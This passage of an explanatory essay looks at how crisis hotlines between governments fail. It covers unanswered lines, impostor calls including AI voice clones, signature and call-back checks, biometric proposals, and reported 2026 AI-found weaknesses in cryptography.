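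The telephones worked, but China chose not to answer. Some Chinese officials compare a hotline to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to speed. They fear that American ships and aircraft would take more risks near China's coast if Washington could count on a call to ease tensions afterwards. Refusing to answer is also an easy way to express anger. The two countries' top diplomats still met in Munich two weeks after the balloon fell, and the leaders of their armed forces started talking again in December 2023, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in California.

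### Impostors

A hotline protects officials only when they use it, and they now do much of their business on ordinary telephones and video calls. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen still held hostages in Mumbai, a hoax caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The president's staff had skipped the usual verification because the situation was so tense. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert for nearly 24 hours.

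The alarm ended after the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, phoned Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. Pakistani officials said the call had come from a number belonging to India's foreign ministry, but callers can fake the number a phone displays. *Dawn* later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison. He used no AI, and a plausible voice was enough to deceive a president who already expected a threat from India.

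The call changed the readiness of a nuclear-armed state's forces, which none of the recent public fakes is known to have done. Thousands of sceptics see a fake video at the same time as its target, and any of them may expose it, but a private call reaches one person, who may act before mentioning it to anyone.

Two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus have reached many Western politicians. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and for some hours it was unclear whether Russia had fired it. That night one of the pranksters, posing as the French president, Emmanuel Macron, spoke to Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, for more than seven minutes. Duda told him that he was being very careful and did not want a war with Russia. His honest answer probably reassured anyone in Moscow who heard it. If Duda had confided that Poland was unready for war,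 the call would have given Russia better evidence than any public statement, because he thought he was talking to a friend.

In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with a man who looked like Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, became suspicious when he complained about Ukrainian refugees cheating the German benefits system and asked for help sending young men home to fight. Her office called it a deepfake, and so have many accounts since. Reporters from the German television programme *Kontraste* found that the footage came from a real interview Klitschko had given that spring, which the impostors had apparently cut up and replayed to fit the conversation. Vovan and Lexus said they were responsible.

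Later impostors did use AI, or seem to have. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with what looked and sounded like Ukraine's recently departed foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found this out of character and ended the call. In June 2025 someone used the messaging app Signal to pose as Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The impostor left some of them voice messages in an AI imitation of Rubio's voice. The State Department said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

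The picture convinced Giffey and Cardin, but what the caller said made them suspicious. A language model given a minister's speeches and interviews could avoid many slips of that kind, answer questions in the minister's style and do so in several calls at once. It could not hide the purpose of the call so easily, because an impostor who wants a senator to endorse missile strikes has to bring them up at some point.

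### Checking a message step by step

Suppose a missile from state B hits an empty depot in state A at 3 a.m. Twenty minutes later, A's defence minister gets a phone call from someone who sounds exactly like B's defence minister. The caller says the launch was an accident and begs A not to retaliate. A's minister has to find out who is calling and then decide whether to believe him.

The voice is now weak evidence of who is calling. Suppose the minister initially thinks the call is as likely to be a hoax as not, and that nine out of ten impostors would have a voice clone good enough to sound right. A perfect match then raises the chance that the call is genuine only from 50 to 53 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45)).

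If the call came over the line that the two ministries set up for this purpose, the caller must have access to B's end of it. That rules out a prisoner with a mobile phone, but not a rebellious officer who has taken over the room or a hacker who has broken into the equipment.

**A cryptographic key.** B's ministry can send the same words in writing with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret number can make. In a toy version of the widely used RSA method, B publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. A program condenses the message to a number, say 4. B's computer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. A's computer raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the condensed message. If someone had altered the text so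 that it condensed to 5, the two numbers would differ.

A matching signature shows that the sender holds B's secret number and that nobody has changed the text. Anyone who stole the number or worked it out could also sign messages as B. Working it out is easy here because 33 is 3 × 11, but very hard when the published number has hundreds of digits. The message also needs a time or a serial number, or an intruder could record a genuine apology and replay it after a deliberate attack.

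A's minister can check a call by hanging up and ringing B's ministry on a number from A's own directory, never one that the caller supplied. An impostor would then have to control B's switchboard too. If only one impostor in a hundred could manage that, a confirmed call back raises the chance that the first call was genuine from 53 to about 99 percent. Calling back takes a few minutes and needs no new equipment. In 2008, a call to Mukherjee's office could have prevented Pakistan's alert.

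The ministers may have agreed on a list of code words at their last meeting. The right word shows that the speaker has seen the list. Each word should work only once, because an eavesdropper could repeat it. A separate word can signal that the speaker is acting under threat, which a key or a call back would not reveal.

After all four checks, A's minister can be nearly certain that B's government is on the line. He still can't tell whether the apology is sincere, because a government that had attacked on purpose would use the same line, signature and code word. Soviet officials lied to Kennedy in person about the missiles in Cuba. An offer that A's minister can verify would help, such as switching off the radars beside B's other launchers while A's satellites watch.

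Authentication makes lying riskier. If B signs its messages digitally, A can show other governments exactly what B promised. If they instead authenticate messages with a shared secret key, B could claim that A wrote the message itself. But leaders do not always want lasting proof. A channel that signed and stored everything might have made Kennedy's secret concession on the missiles in Turkey harder to offer.

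### The Institute for Security and Technology's proposals

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has studied how crisis channels fail. Its report *Securing the Signal* (Steins, May 2025) describes four dangers and illustrates each with a case.

The line that American and Russian officers used to keep their forces apart in Syria is an example of a hotline with unclear rules. Steins writes that Russia began to send ambiguous threats over it, so each side came to doubt the other's messages. Before one attack, Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, and they answered that they were staying. Russia misread the reply and attacked, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

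This appears to be the battle near Khasham on 7 February 2018, but American officials gave a different account of it. They said they had called the Russians as a hostile force gathered, and the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told the Senate that Russian commanders "assured us it was not their people". American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the force, which included Russian mercenaries. On that version, the line worked and both sides knew who was speaking, but the Russian commanders either gave a false answer or did not know what the mercenaries were doing.

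China is the example of a state using a channel for pressure or delay. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risks, it supported better communication only after wider security conditions had improved, and Russia echoed this argument. The fake Klitschko call is the example of AI impersonation, though *Kontraste*'s reporting makes it a poor example of AI use. The last danger is physical disruption of the line. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion or a special weapon, can disable electronics over a wide area, and a cyberattack can cut a line at a critical moment. Steins gives no case in which either has disabled a hotline.

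Steins proposes that crisis devices check the sender's biometrics as well as the key, to stop impostors. He rates four methods by how secure they are, how easily different states could adopt them, and how open they are to misuse.

| Method | Security | Ease of adoption across states | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprint | Medium | High | High |
| Retina or iris scan | High | Medium | Low |
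| Fingerprint | Medium to high | High | Medium to low |
| Face recognition | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than test results. The rating for voices is plausible, since hours of any leader's speeches are public, and a clone good enough to fool a colleague may also fool a machine. An iris scan is safer but less convenient, because it needs special equipment and the leader in front of it, while a voice check needs only a microphone.

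Rivals would also hesitate to hand over the data. Retina scans can show signs of diabetes and high blood pressure, and governments closely guard information about their leaders' health. A person whose fingerprint has leaked cannot get a new one. As a partial solution, the sender's own device could keep the scan and add a signed confirmation to the message. The receiver would then have to trust a device that its rival controls, which is acceptable if the threat is an outsider, because a government that wants to lie can have its real leader send the false message.

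The fingerprint scan would be most useful when it is unclear who is in charge. Some of Kennedy's advisers wondered about this in 1962, and in August 1991 plotters in Moscow cut the telephones at the holiday house where they were holding Mikhail Gorbachev. Anyone holding the terminal could use the key. A fingerprint would show that the leader was there, but not whether he was being threatened.

Steins also suggests preset codes with fixed meanings, such as "No launch detected". These would avoid the problem with words like *mokusatsu*, because both sides would agree on the meanings in advance and wouldn't need a translator or a language model. But the codes would cover only situations that the planners had foreseen.

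Steins also proposes voluntary rules for using hotlines, regular exchanges that build trust, and a network of hardened radio and satellite stations that would keep working after an attack. He admits that the network would be expensive and that rivals might see it as preparation for war, but he does not estimate its cost. A state that expects its communications to survive a nuclear war may look readier to fight one. Regular exchanges cost little, but they can reveal military activity. Voluntary rules, such as a promise to answer at any hour, cost the least, but Steins expects mistrust to delay their adoption. China could have answered in 2023 without any agreement, and a voluntary rule would only have made its refusal slightly more embarrassing.

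Governments, including those of Poland and Pakistan, can adopt some measures without a rival's agreement. A ministry can forbid its staff to connect a foreign leader's call until someone has called back to verify it, and can refuse to discuss military matters over a commercial app.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Digital signatures depend on problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects American civilian networks (CISA) announced in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts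 said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The discoveries are nevertheless real. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December a new and valid finding about algorithms in current use. He did not expect criminals to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. They also said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

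None of this shows that anyone can forge a message on a hotline. The one-time tapes of 1963 did not depend on a hard mathematical problem, so no advance in mathematics could break them. Governments do not publish how they protect their current lines. The NSA also told operators of classified American networks to remove several encryption methods, but according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), its guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and none of them is approved for such networks anyway. An earlier attack, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), worked only on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for data, and did not affect any system in use.

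The news matters more for everyday official business, which runs on commercial telephones, email and websites. A government that could exploit such a weakness might read private messages or, if the weakness affects signatures, sign a false order that passes every automatic check. Replacing the old methods will take years. Matishak and Martin report that American agencies have until 2030 to protect their most valuable systems against eavesdropping and until 2031 to replace their digital signatures.

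The two kinds of risk also differ in timing. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later, so a secret concession made today could come out in a future dispute. A forged signature can do harm only once somebody is able to make one. The known impostors have not needed to forge signatures. Signal's encryption worked as intended when someone used the app to impersonate Secretary of State Rubio, because it protects a conversation from outsiders but does not prove who is at the other end.

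Doubt about keys could do some damage before any forgery appears. A leader who regrets a signed promise could now claim that somebody had forged it using a secret flaw, and nobody outside the few governments and companies that know the details could refute this. Russia or China might also suspect that the United States can read or imitate their messages, and so use their hotlines less, though there is no sign yet that either has done so. Two governments with this worry could return to the 1963 method and have their embassies carry home fresh random keys, which would now fit on a memory card.
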